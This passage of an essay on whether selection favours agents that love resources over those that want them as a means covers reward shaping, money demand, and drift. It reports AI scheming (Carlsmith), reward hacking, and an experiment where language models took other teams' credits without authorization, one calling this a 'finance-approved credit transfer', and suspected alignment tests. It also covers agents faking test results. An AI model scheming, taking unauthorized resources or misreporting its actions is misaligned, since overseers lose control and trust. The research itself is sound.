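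Without discounting (γ = 1), such an agent enjoys each gain and equally dislikes each loss. Suppose a civilization starts with 10 star systems, expands to 1,000 and then spends them all on happy lives. It values its gains at +990 and its losses at −1,000, for a total of −10. Spending its 10 systems on the first day would also have given a total of −10. Its feelings about owning things give it no reason to prefer either plan, so it chooses the one that creates more happy lives, as the Eudaimonians would.

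With discounting, the match is less natural. If γ is 0.95, the formula subtracts 5% of the agent's holdings from its reward for each year that it keeps them. Without that penalty, the agent would have a reason to delay spending, because a loss next year counts for less than a loss today.

The match also depends on the state in which the civilization ends. If it could stop with 500 systems unspent, its total would be 490 instead of −10, so it might choose to do that. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) handles the undiscounted case by assuming that the agent always reaches a single end state, whose potential is zero.

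Endless growth is also a problem, because the theorem covers a finite number of states, in which the potential cannot rise forever. Suppose holdings grow by 5% a year and the agent values next year's benefits at 96% of this year's. The leftover term then grows by a factor of 1.05 × 0.96, or 1.008, every year that the agent spends nothing. An instrumental accumulator with the same patience might face the puzzle of when to drink a wine that always improves, and would need self-control to stop waiting, whereas an agent that enjoys gains would be happy never to stop.

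Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. In Klassen's example, a bicycle loses 1 for each move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To encourage progress, the trainer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. Moving forward once and back once now earns 1 in total, and the bicycle can repeat this forever. If the trainer also subtracts 3 for each move away, the round trip loses 2, as it did before the trainer changed the rewards.

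In a 1998 paper that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. An acquirer has similar incentives because it values gains and doesn't mind losses, and selection can easily act on that.

Enjoying gains can steer an agent towards resources before it has worked out what they are for, but an initial belief that resources are useful can have the same effect. Wiewiora (2003) showed this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* by comparing a learner that receives the extra reward F with one that receives nothing extra but starts out with higher estimates of how useful each high-potential state will be. Given the same experiences, the two revise their estimates by the same amounts. They also choose each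 action with the same probability, as long as they choose by comparing the estimates for the available actions. So if selection favours quick learners, it may produce agents born liking resources or agents born believing resources to be useful, and their behaviour wouldn't show which.

### Liking to own things

A reward for simply holding resources is different, because it does not cancel. Suppose the race is over and nothing grows any more. Each star system is worth 1 if the agent spends it on happy lives, and h for every year that the agent keeps it. Keeping it forever is then worth

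h + γh + γ²h + … = h/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.99 and h is 0.005, this comes to 0.5, so the agent spends the system. If h is 0.02, it comes to 2, and the agent never spends. If γ is 0.999, the agent never spends even when h is 0.005, because keeping the system is worth 5. The patience that keeps the Eudaimonians competitive can therefore make a slight liking for ownership outweigh everything else.

During the race, however, agents that would later spend their resources and agents that would not may all reinvest everything they have. Selection would then not favour either type, even though some would go on to fill the universe with happy lives and others would leave it full of star systems that are maintained but empty.

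*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much an observer with unlimited data could learn about what an agent wants. If the agent always acts optimally and the environment is fixed, the observer can't tell apart any two sets of rewards that make the same actions best. The paper also proves that, if rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly may imply almost anything wherever actions have different results in a new environment. The end of the race changes the environment in this way, because launching a probe no longer wins a star.

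Agents' behaviour reveals more about their preferences when they make mistakes. In one standard model, an agent choosing between two options picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + eᵈ), where d is how much less the agent values it. An agent that values reinvesting a star by 4 more than wasting it will waste it about 2% of the time, while an agent for which the difference is only 1 will waste it 27% of the time. Both prefer reinvesting, but the second grows more slowly, so selection can act on how strongly an agent prefers to reinvest. A love of gains in the form F still doesn't affect behaviour, because it adds the same amount to the value of every option the agent has, which leaves d unchanged.

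### Wanting money and needing it

Economists found a similar equivalence when they tried to explain why people hold cash that earns no interest. Some models assume that people like having money. Others assume that people value only what they buy, and that money makes buying easier. *Functional equivalence between liquidity costs and the utility of money* (Feenstra, 1986) showed that the two kinds of model are equivalent when suitably interpreted.

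To see how this works, suppose a household buys goods worth c while holding an amount m of money, and shopping costs it another c/m in trips to the bank and other nuisances. Its total outlay is x = c + c/m, so the goods it gets are

c = x × m/(1 + m)

With m = 1, only half of its outlay goes on goods, and with m = 9, 90% does. If the household values goods at ln c, we can rewrite this value as

ln x + ln(m/(1 + m))

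The second term looks just like a desire for money for its own sake. An economist who saw only how much the household spent and how much cash it held could not tell whether it enjoyed having cash or merely disliked going to the bank.

This match requires the love of money to weaken at the right rate as holdings grow. Going from 9 to 99 units adds 0.095 to the household's value, and going from 99 to 999 adds only 0.009. A miser who cares as much about the thousandth coin as about the tenth would hold far more. The match also lasts only as long as shopping costs stay the same. If payment cards removed those costs, the household would no longer need cash, but someone who loved cash would keep it.

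### Why patient agents head for the same places

These equivalences compare agents that share a final end, where one agent also likes resources. The Eudaimonians and the Locusts have different ends, so they will act alike only if the same intermediate positions suit both. Some experiments by Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and his collaborators suggest that this becomes more likely as agents look further ahead.

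One study placed a simulated agent in a maze and gave every cell a random reward between 0 and 1. It then measured how well an agent starting from each cell could do in the future, averaged over many such sets of rewards. This average is the cell's instrumental value to an agent that does not yet know what it will want.

For a short-sighted agent, all the junctions in the maze were about equally valuable, because each offered several cells to move to next. For a far-sighted agent, value was concentrated in a few cells near the centre. From one junction near the edge, the agent's best cell could be 10 steps away, while from a central junction with just as many exits, no cell was more than 7 steps away. As the researchers raised the discount factor from 0.01 to 0.99, value became increasingly concentrated near the centre. They found the same pattern in an irregular grid of 220 cells.

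This fits Christiano's idea that agents with different hopes for the distant future have similar reasons to gain influence now. It also suggests that patience makes rivals want the same places, giving them more to fight over. Harris was cautious about this because these runs had only one agent in the maze. In later experiments with two agents, he and his collaborators found that agents with unrelated goals tended to compete by default, at least in the settings they tried.

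The averages can also mislead, because an agent whose best cell is right beside it will go straight there and never visit the centre, however valuable the centre is on average. Nothing in the maze compounds, so the experiments are about whether agents agree on where to stand, not on how much to accumulate.

In a reply to a reader, Harris imagined superintelligent agents that each wanted to make paperclips, thumbtacks, safety pins or pencils. All of them might first turn the Earth into a giant computer, and their behaviour would differ only once they used it to make the item they wanted. He called the scenario hypothetical, but pointed out that one could test a small version by checking whether an agent's power first rises and then falls on the way to its goal.

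### Starting numbers, conversions and luck

Suppose the two types behave alike until the competition ends. Their shares of the total then depend partly on how many of each there were at the start, since equal growth leaves the shares unchanged.

Another is how often each type turns into the other. Suppose that in each generation one in 1,000 instrumental accumulators has heirs that come to love resources for their own sake, and one in 4,000 terminal accumulators has heirs that come to want something else. Whatever the starting numbers, the terminal accumulators' share will move towards

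(1/1,000)/(1/1,000 + 1/4,000) = 80%

It will get halfway there in about 550 generations. In Price's equation, the selection term is zero throughout, and all of this change belongs to the second term. A universe full of terminal accumulators would therefore not prove that competition had favoured them, because other agents might tend to turn into them.

The third source is luck, which matters most while settlers are few. Suppose settlement begins with one colony of each type, and each new colony comes from an existing colony chosen at random. If the first new colony comes from the Locusts, they have two of the three colonies and are twice as likely as the other type to found the next one. Starting from one colony each, the Locusts' long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Starting from 100 colonies each, it has a 95% chance of falling between 43% and 57%.

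### How small an advantage can matter

In practice, the types may differ very slightly, for example because Eudaimonian probes have to carry extra instructions. Whether such a small advantage has any effect depends on how large it is compared with the effects of chance.

Suppose a region has room for N colonies, half of each type. From time to time a colony fails and a copy of another takes its place. Whenever this changes the balance between the types, the change is 1 + s times as likely to favour the Locusts as the Eudaimonians. Eventually one type will hold every colony. The probability that it is the Locusts is

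1/(1 + (1 + s)^(−N/2))

which for small s is close to 1/(1 + e^(−Ns/2)). The size of the advantage and the number of colonies matter only through their product, Ns. With an advantage of 1%, the Locusts' prospects are as follows.

| Number of colonies (N) | N × s | Chance that the Locusts take over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 51% |
| 100 | 1 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 100 | almost certain |

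An advantage reliably outweighs chance only if Ns, the population size times the advantage, is well above 1. Population geneticists call differences below that level nearly neutral. Even an advantage above that level is often lost by chance while it is rare. If a single Locust colony with a 1% advantage appears among 999 Eudaimonian ones, it has only about a 1% chance of taking over, which is still ten times its chance with no advantage.

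Shulman guessed that carrying instructions would slow the Eudaimonians by perhaps a trillionth. If that made s one trillionth, there would have to be far more than a trillion colonies for the Locusts' advantage to outweigh luck. If there are 4 billion reachable galaxies and each acts as one colony, Ns is 0.004 and the Locusts' chance of taking over is 50.05%. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars and each star counts as a colony, Ns is 400 million and luck hardly matters.

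But selection would also need time. An advantage of a trillionth multiplies the ratio of Locusts to Eudaimonians by 1.000000000001 in each generation, so the Locusts' share takes about a trillion generations to rise from 50% to 73%. If probes travel at nearly the speed of light and stop every 10 light-years, a trillion generations would take at least 10 trillion years, over 700 times the present age of the universe. A race across 10 billion light-years would last only about a billion generations, enough to raise the Locusts' share from 50% to 50.025%.

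Chance also has more influence than the number of colonies suggests. On a frontier like Hanson's, most colonies fall behind and leave no descendants at the front, so the leaders at any time descend from a few lucky ancestors.

Selection could have a much larger effect on software minds of the kind Bostrom imagined. If they copied themselves once a minute, they would go through a trillion generations in about 1.9 million years, and there could also be a great many of them. A handicap that would never matter in a fleet of probes could then determine which minds filled the computers at home before the probes had reached the next large galaxy.

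### The same reward for different motives

Developers of AI systems face a similar problem, because training selects systems by their behaviour and different motives can produce the same behaviour. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes several motives that might lead a system to perform well in training. Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins. One system might want gold coins. Another might want any round gold object, but it would behave the same way if coins were the only such objects it ever saw. A third might want the reward itself. A fourth, which Carlsmith calls a schemer, might want power later and collect coins because good performance is the way to get it.

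The third system resembles a terminal accumulator, because it wants for its own sake what the selection process rewards. The schemer resembles the Eudaimonians, although its final end may be much less pleasant. Carlsmith imagined evolution continuing for a very long time with human technology frozen at its present level. He asked whether the people who came to dominate would value spreading their genes or having as many children as possible, or whether they would have other long-term plans and spread their genes as a means to them. He offered this only as a loose analogy, but his question is nearly the same as the one about the Locusts.

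When selection can't distinguish between motives, it matters which arises more easily. One argument for expecting schemers is that a huge variety of final goals would lead a system to behave well as part of a scheme, while only a few would lead it to behave equally well for other reasons. Counting goals the same way would suggest that most agents that accumulate resources want them as a means to something else, since there are countless things to spend resources on and only a few ways of wanting them for their own sake.

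Carlsmith gave the counting argument some weight, but warned against inferring probabilities directly from the count. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican food tonight because he prefers it. Even enormous ratios can be misleading. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other suitable goal, and each training step can halve the number of goals still in play, a hundred extra steps would be enough to overcome the ratio, which may not be many in a large training run. Schemers might also lose some reward because they have to do more reasoning. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system that is somewhat better than human, has coherent goals, understands its situation, and is trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks.

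Carlsmith also described an objection by Katja Grace that applies to the Eudaimonians. Once a schemer is earning as much reward as it can, its performance no longer depends on what it ultimately wants, so training could turn a schemer that wants paperclips into one that wants staples without any loss of reward. A schemer that expected this would have less reason to scheme. Similarly, while the Eudaimonians are racing as hard as they can, a copying error that replaced happy lives with staples in a probe's instructions would not slow the probe down, so selection would not remove the error. Carlsmith thought such drift could well be a problem for schemers that hope to protect their goals by performing well, unless schemers with different goals could coordinate. He also suggested that a system's goals may be linked to its skills, in which case improving the skills would keep changing the goals.

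In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a "behavioral selection model" for predicting the motives of AI systems. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post by one of them, explains that the model is used to work out which patterns of thought would cause themselves to have influence once training is over. The post describes three kinds. Fitness-seekers want that influence, or something closely tied to it such as reward, for its own sake. Schemers want it as a means to some long-term goal. Kludges are bundles of narrower aims, such as flattering the user, that happened to work in training. If there is a single best way to behave in training, the best versions of all three will behave that way.

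The post's author acknowledges that the model leaves out AI systems' reflection on their own motives, which might be the main influence on those motives. The author also expects culture to shape AI motives, much as it has shaped human ones, once systems can remember more and learn from one another while in use. Two systems that were equivalent throughout training could then come to want quite different things without further selection on their behaviour.

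Even without such changes, different motives can lead to very different behaviour after training. AI systems often "reward hack", meaning they get a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. A system that hacks because it wants reward might look for new and drastic ways to get it as it becomes more capable, while one that merely picked up a few tricks is much less likely to. To tell which kind a system is, researchers have to vary the circumstances, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) does by giving a system opposite beliefs about what its grader prefers.

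## Tests that tell the two types apart, and who could use them

We could also tell the two bakers apart by changing their circumstances. If each were given a boat, only the one who loves baking would still get up at four to bake. An observer can test agents that gather resources in much the same way, by changing what the resources lead to and watching whether the agents still gather them.

### Six tests

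The table sets out six ways of doing this, assuming that the agent believes what the observer tells it.

| Test | Instrumental accumulator | Terminal accumulator | What could mislead the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the final end cheaply in exchange for resources | Sells if the offer beats what it could get by waiting | Refuses | An agent that expects high returns may refuse a good offer |
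| Make the resource useless for anything except further growth | Stops gathering | Carries on | Habit, or a hope that the resource will become useful again |
| Announce a last period | Spends everything | Goes on gathering or holding | The agent may doubt the announcement, or want to leave something to its heirs |
| Offer more than any further end could use | Turns down the surplus if taking it costs effort | Takes it | Many ends have no upper limit |
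| Offer a burn that destroys more than it brings in | Refuses | Accepts if it wants speed, refuses if it wants a large total | The agent may expect gains that the observer has overlooked |
| Offer a truce that secures what each side holds | Accepts if it expects no more from racing | Refuses if it wants to expand, accepts if it wants to keep what it has | The agent may distrust the other side, or sign and plan to cheat |

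The test must offer the Eudaimonians more happy lives than they could eventually support by keeping and investing the resources. Suppose they earn 5% a year and expect the race to end in a century. Resources that could support one happy life today would by then support about 131, so the Eudaimonians should refuse an offer of 100 happy lives for those resources, and an observer who stopped there would mistake them for Locusts. They should accept an offer of 200.

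Raising the offer step by step reveals more than making a single offer, because an agent may want resources partly for their own sake and partly for what it can do with them. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that AI models probably fall on a continuous spectrum between seeking reward for its own sake and seeking it as a means, and the same could be true of resources. If an agent with the Eudaimonians' prospects holds out for 200 happy lives instead of 131, the difference measures how much it likes having the resources, while a pure terminal accumulator would refuse every offer.

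An observer who wants to offer an agent more than it could use has to know how much the agent's goal requires. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which examines communities of language-model agents, counts an action as power-seeking if the agent mainly wants control, influence or more resources than it needs to survive in the short term. Under this rule, an attack counts as self-preservation if the agent is starving and as power-seeking if it already has plenty. The rule would not distinguish the Locusts from the Eudaimonians, because both gather far more than they need to survive.

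The burn and the truce identify expanders but not misers, because misers would respond to both tests much as the Eudaimonians would. The observer could better identify misers by announcing a last period. The Eudaimonians would then start turning their stars into happy lives, while the misers would keep theirs.

### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists use a method called outcome devaluation to find out why animals do what they have learned to do. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Afterwards, they let some of the rats eat pellets and then injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. Other rats had the same pellets and injections, but at different times. After several rounds, the rats that had fallen ill after eating ate fewer pellets than the others.

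The rats could then press the lever again, but this time no pellets came out. If pellets had come out, a rat could have tasted one and learned on the spot that pressing now led to something nasty. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others, so they had apparently been pressing to get pellets. A rat that just enjoyed pressing levers would have had no reason to slow down.

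After longer training, rats often keep pressing a lever for pellets they no longer want. The pressing may have become a habit that no longer depends on what it leads to, rather than something the rats love for its own sake. A firm that has reinvested its profits for fifty years might also carry on out of habit. An observer can tell a habit from a desire by offering a new way of getting the same thing. Someone who loves coins will learn the new way, but someone who is merely in the habit of collecting them from one place has no reason to.

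The observer also has to choose carefully what to make useless. Once a withdrawn banknote buys nothing, a saver loses interest in it, but a collector may still want it. An agent that loves wealth in general will lose interest too, because the note is no longer wealth. To separate the Locusts from the Eudaimonians, the observer would need a region that only the Locusts would settle, where the stars could fuel more probes but could never support a happy life, and where only more such stars lay beyond.

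### Language models and useless shortcuts

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) made a similar comparison with ten language models. They gave the models seven tasks at a computer terminal, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and several shortcuts involved taking resources, such as credits from another team's budget. In one version of each task, the model was allowed to use the shortcut, and doing so helped it finish. In another, the shortcut was still allowed but didn't help.

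Each version had 210 runs. Making the shortcut useless reduced its use by 7.6 percentage points, from 17 runs to 1. One would expect this if the models took resources to finish their tasks. In a further version, the researchers forbade the shortcut and blocked the official procedure, so only the shortcut would work. The models then used it in 37 runs, compared with 4 when the official procedure was open. In one of those 37 runs, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took exactly 500 from another team. An agent that wanted credits for their own sake might have taken more. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

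This is only modest evidence about what the models want. Two Gemini models took about two thirds of the shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. The tasks were also short, so a model that liked having resources would have had little time to enjoy them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that they recorded what the models did, not what their goals were.

Asking an agent why it took something may not help much either. One Gemini model moved credits without authorization and then called this a "finance-approved credit transfer". The researchers did not treat such mismatches as proof of deliberate deception, but an observer who relied on the model's account would still have got the wrong answer.

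A test can also cause the behaviour it is meant to detect. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh recommend giving a model instructions with only one reasonable meaning, avoiding hints that push it towards the behaviour in question, and making the situation realistic. The same advice applies to tests of accumulators. An agent may hoard because someone told it to get as much as it can, or because the test looks like a game and hoarding is usually how to win games.

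### What people will pay for power

Experiments on people show how to measure whether someone likes a thing for itself, separately from what it brings. In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) examined how much 193 students would pay for power over another person's earnings. In each round, two players started with $12.30 each, and one of them could spend up to $2 on power. At the best exchange rate, a dollar let her raise or lower her partner's earnings by any amount up to $4. Buying power could only reduce her own earnings, so she had no financial reason to buy any.

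She might still have wanted her partner to have more money, or less. Gidseg used three methods to separate this motive from a liking for power. Students played the same game with points that nobody could exchange for anything, which is a form of outcome devaluation. They also chose directly between the outcome they had bought and the one in which both players kept $12.30. Finally, Gidseg recorded how often they bought more power than they used. For example, a student might spend a dollar on the right to add up to $4 to her partner's earnings and then add only $2, when the right to add $2 cost 50 cents.

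On average, students spent about 60 cents a round on power over money and 59 cents on power over worthless points. They left about a quarter of the power they bought unused. Those who bought power more than once usually preferred the even split when they could choose it directly, so they had not bought power just for the outcome. Gidseg sorted the students into four types by how they used power over money. The ranges in the last column reflect which game the students played first.

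| Type | Share of students | Effect on partner's earnings | Average spending on power over money | Share of points rounds in which they bought power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capricious | 37% | Sometimes raised them, sometimes lowered them | $0.93 | 66–71% |
| Benevolent | 28% | Never lowered them | $0.56 | 37–46% |
| Selfish | 24% | Bought power once at most | $0.03 | 3–12% |
| Malevolent | 10% | Never raised them | $0.85 | 40–75% |

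The points game helps explain these differences. Malevolent students who had first played for money bought much less power over points, so they had partly wanted their partners to lose money. Benevolent students bought about the same amount of power in both games. They seem to have liked the power to help even when it helped nobody.

However, power cost the students less than it appears. Gidseg paid each student for only one of 50 rounds, chosen at random, so a dollar spent in any one round cost the student about 2 cents on average. A student who enjoyed being in charge could enjoy it in every round. The experiment is therefore better evidence that many people like power for its own sake than that they would give up much for it. Some students may also have bought power because it was the only interesting thing to do.

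The experiment also doesn't identify people who want money for its own sake. A miser would have bought no power and so would have counted as selfish, as would someone saving for a boat. An experimenter would have to change what the money could buy to tell the two apart.

People might also value control over their own affairs for itself. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) found that a large majority of its subjects did. In the experiment, one person could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand both decisions to someone with different interests while setting a minimum level of effort. The researchers looked for the minimum at which she would be equally happy to keep control or give it up. At that minimum, each option amounted to a gamble with known chances of winning money.

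Suppose she would accept $10 for certain in place of the gamble that came with keeping control, and $11.60 in place of the gamble that came with giving it up. She was equally happy keeping control or giving it up, so control must have been worth $1.60 to her. In an earlier version of the paper, people gave up more than 16% on average for control. Some of them may have disliked depending on another person more than they liked being in charge. Gidseg's design avoids this problem, because a student always knew what she herself would earn.

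Different tests can also give different results for the same person. Buying power over worthless points and preferring the even split to an outcome one had paid for should both indicate a liking for power, but Gidseg found almost no correlation between them in individual rounds (−0.03) and only a weak one across people (about 0.25). One possible reason is that a student who likes power a little may refuse to pay for it when it achieves nothing. An agent could similarly show a clear liking for resources in one test and none in another.

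### Agents that expect a test

All of these tests work less well on an agent that expects them. A trading alliance that wants to keep Locusts out might ask every applicant to spend 10% of its resources on its final end. If membership raised growth from 5% to 6% a year, a Locust that pretended to care about happy lives would make up its loss in about 11 years and be better off from then on. If the alliance demanded half of its resources, recovery would take about 73 years, which a patient Locust could still accept. The Eudaimonians would lose the same share, but they would get some happy lives in return.

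The Eudaimonians might also imitate the Locusts by turning down a good truce or burning a galaxy at a loss, because a rival is more likely to give way to an opponent it believes will never stop.

An agent has reason to fake a test result whenever it would gain more from the result than it would lose by faking it. In a last period this reason mostly disappears, because little depends on the result afterwards, but by then the observer can do little with the answer. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem, since they cannot safely give a system the chance to seize control in order to see whether it would.

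Observers can make imitation harder by hiding small tests among ordinary choices, so that an agent would have to pretend all the time. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to make their tasks look like ordinary work, but 11 of 1,680 transcripts contained clear signs that the model suspected a test. In one, a Gemini model reasoned, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." Other models may have suspected a test without mentioning it.

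Punishing agents that fail a test can make later tests less useful. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes this risk for a model that pleases its graders as a means to something else. Further training might change what the model believes about its graders without changing its values. Similarly, a Locust that loses a trading partner by refusing a truce may learn to accept the next one while its values stay the same.

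### Who could act on the answer

Funders would want to know whether an agent will ever spend its resources on the end it promised. A donor who funds a foundation to build a hospital in fifty years would be disappointed to learn that the foundation only wanted a large endowment. A reader commenting on Shulman's 2012 post doubted that anyone would build a final purpose into space probes, because the builders would gain nothing from it and plain replicators would be easier to make. Shulman replied that the first launches would require a huge mobilization of resources, and that Locusts are not "exciting to rally around". Probes with a further purpose could offer their backers defence, scientific information and perhaps some resources from nearby stars.

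This would select against terminal accumulators before the race began, and if all the fleets then grew at the same rate, the Locusts would never catch up. Shulman's point is weaker if launches become cheap, since someone who wanted to send out Locusts would not have to persuade anyone else. It is also weaker if Locusts grow faster than the other fleets, because they may then catch up from a small start.

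Allies care more about whether an agent will keep a bargain. At Carlsmith's talk, an audience member asked why everyone couldn't agree to tolerate all values except those of locusts, since no one can trade with locusts. Carlsmith thought this might work if only a narrow range of values caused trouble, but he would also exclude sadists and wanted to check other possible threats one by one. He had earlier compared locusts to leopards, which don't become more cooperative when someone cooperates with them.

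A rule of this kind would admit some terminal accumulators and exclude some agents that want resources only as a means. A miser, for example, is an excellent partner for a truce. A civilization that wants resources only to create happy lives is a terrible partner if it regards any star left to others as an outrage. The truce test is therefore more useful to an ally than a test of what the agent ultimately wants.

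Regulators may have to act before an agent has done anything wrong, which makes mistakes more serious. Suppose that 1 agent in 100 is a terminal accumulator, and that a test flags 90% of terminal accumulators but also 10% of other agents. Among 1,000 agents, the test would flag 9 terminal accumulators and 99 others. If a regulator excluded every flagged agent, about 92% of those excluded would not be terminal accumulators. Carlsmith compared preemptive measures like this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

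Even an inaccurate test can have a large effect on selection. Suppose the two types start with equal resources, the test has the same error rates, and agents that fail it lose everything. Terminal accumulators hold 10% of the remaining resources after one test, and about 1/730 after three independent tests. The selection term in Price's equation is now negative for terminal accumulators because other agents are limiting their resources.

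But the tests would also favour terminal accumulators that are good at hiding what they want. If 1 in 100 of them passes as easily as an instrumental accumulator does, and its successors inherit the skill, the terminal accumulators' share will settle at about 1% however many tests follow. If they also grow slightly faster than instrumental accumulators, their share will then start to rise again.

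Exclusion is also hard to keep up, because any member of the alliance could gain by secretly trading with the agents the others have shut out. Agents that never joined may also be a threat. Another audience member asked Carlsmith what would happen if a civilization restrained competition at home and then met alien power maximizers. He agreed that the civilization would lose or get caught in an arms race, but he guessed that life is so rare that we may never meet anyone.

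An alliance need not be weaker than the agents it excludes. If its members earn 6% a year by trading with one another, they will outgrow Locusts that earn 5% on their own and another half a percentage point by burning resources. But trade between galaxies would take millions of years, so exclusion would probably have to have most of its effect before the probes left home.

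## Whether a direct desire for resources works more reliably than a reasoned one

A Locust that learns of a new star within reach wants it for its own sake. The Eudaimonians want the star only because they have concluded that it will help them create happy lives later, and they have to keep reaching that conclusion for as long as the race lasts. If they reason perfectly, this makes no difference. But reasoning takes time and sometimes goes wrong, so an agent that wants resources directly might do slightly better, even against rivals that divert no resources from the race.

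### What mistakes cost

Suppose that each civilization gets one opportunity to expand each year, that the Eudaimonians misjudge 1 opportunity in 100, and that each mistake costs them 10% of that year's growth. On average they lose

1/100 × 10% = 0.1%

of their growth. If the Locusts grow by 5% a year, the Eudaimonians grow by 4.995%. After a thousand years they have about 95% as much as the Locusts, and after a hundred thousand years less than 1%.

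Slow reasoning could reduce growth more than faulty reasoning does. If the Eudaimonians stopped growing for one day a year to check whether they still had reason to expand, they would lose another 1/365, or about 0.27%, of their growth.

Unlike a leak, which takes a share of wealth, this handicap takes a share of growth, so it matters less as growth slows. If a civilization spreads through space at a constant speed, its growth slows greatly over time. If it never competes with its rival for the same stars, losing 0.1% of its growth would shrink it by only about 4% relative to the rival between its thousandth year and its billionth. Even a steady handicap matters only if there are enough colonies for selection to outweigh luck.

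Most mistakes don't add to the Eudaimonians' handicap, because Locusts make them too. A Locust can misread a star map or pack too little fuel as easily as a Eudaimonian can. The only extra mistake Eudaimonians can make is misjudging whether more resources will help them create happy lives.

### Why parents look after their children

The closest worked-out precedent is in *Unto Others* (1998), where the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson asked how evolution might have led parents to care for their children. Parents might want their children to do well for its own sake. They might instead want only pleasure and freedom from pain, but feel good when their children thrive and bad when they don't. Or they might have both motives.

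Sober and Wilson compared these designs by asking how likely each was to be available for selection to act on, how reliably it would produce care, and how much energy it would use. They saw no reason to think a direct desire would have been less available or used more energy. They thought it would be more reliable, and gave four arguments. Stich (2006) examined each of them in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*.

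Two of the arguments are about feelings. A parent who helps her child only to relieve her own distress has to feel distressed whenever she believes the child is in trouble, and this link may sometimes fail. The distress also has to be strong enough to compete with the pleasures of chocolate ice cream or a massage. Stich replied that fear works in much the same way. People have to fear a tiger on the path far more than stubbing a toe as they run away, and evolution produced this difference.

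These two arguments have little force against the Eudaimonians, who don't need to feel anything about stars as long as they believe stars will be useful. Stich noted that the arguments also fail against a parent who helps because she expects to feel bad later if she doesn't.

Sober and Wilson's third argument is that two motives are more reliable than one. Suppose that a direct desire for resources and a reasoned one each miss 1 good opportunity in 100, independently of each other. An agent with both would miss only 1 in 10,000, which would cut its handicap from 0.1% of growth to 0.001%. Stich objected that backups also use resources, and that evolution has often done without them, as with the human heart and liver. In the example, a second motive is worth having only if it uses up less than 0.099% of growth. A second motive may also lead the agent to take more bad opportunities, just as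 a second smoke alarm makes false alarms more likely.

Stich found the fourth argument powerful. A parent who looks after her child in order to feel good may do so less if she finds that it doesn't make her feel good. Sober and Wilson thought her desire to help would last only if she were "trapped by an unalterable illusion". Stich pointed out that she might instead conclude, for example, that she had chosen the wrong way to help. But he agreed that her care rests on a belief that misleading evidence or a bad theory could destroy. Similarly, a Eudaimonian colony might stop expanding if it wrongly believed that distant stars could never support happy lives. That belief would give a Locust colony no reason to stop, because it wants resources for their own sake.

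### Beliefs that evidence does not change

Stich nevertheless thought the argument failed, because not everything that works like a belief is easy to change. He called the kind that resists change "sub-doxastic states". They help to produce people's conclusions, but people usually can't find them by looking inward, and learning new facts has little effect on them. Someone may have mistaken ideas about the grammar of her own language and still speak it perfectly, because the rules she uses don't depend on her ideas about them. Stich also cited the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke, who think that young children have innate assumptions about physical objects, and that these assumptions still influence people after they learn better theories.

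Suppose that a parent wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, but has a built-in assumption, which no evidence can change, that neglecting her child will make her feel bad. Her desire to help is still instrumental, but it is as dependable as a direct desire, so selection would not favour the direct one for its reliability. Stich concluded only that Sober and Wilson's argument leaves open the possibility that parents are selfish.

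Schulz (2011), in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, defended Sober and Wilson's case against Stich's challenges. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, later argued that even if some people do care about others for their own sake, there may be no purely evolutionary explanation for it. The same could be true of a love of money, which heirs might learn from their families even if it never helped anyone get rich.

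Stich's reply works well for space probes, because their builders can decide what a probe is able to reconsider. The Eudaimonians could give every probe a fixed assumption that more stars will mean more happy lives. The probe would then pursue stars as single-mindedly as a Locust, because it would never stop to check its reasons and no rival could argue it out of them.

But the assumption has to lapse when the race is over, or the probe will keep preparing for happy lives that it never creates. Selection during the race won't remove probes with this fault, so the builders have to make sure the assumption lapses.

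### Why evolution gives animals tastes

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) argues that people enjoy foods such as steak because tastes make up for faulty reasoning. If descendants are all that counts in evolution, people could otherwise want only descendants and eat whatever would help them have more.

Their model is about an agent that can accept or reject one option, such as a meal that is risky to get. It succeeds, meaning that it survives to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It sees only imperfect signals of p and q, and has to interpret all of them by the same rule, even if some are much more reliable than others. It puts a value of 1 on success and a value of y on the act of accepting, so y measures its taste for the option. It accepts if

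y + (estimated p − estimated q) > 0

An agent that interprets its signals correctly does best with no taste for resources (y = 0). If it misinterprets them, the best taste makes it indifferent exactly when accepting would, on average, leave its chance of success unchanged.

Now let the option be a nearby star. Suppose that when the agent estimates that taking a star would raise its chance of success by d, the true increase averages

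0.02 + 0.5d

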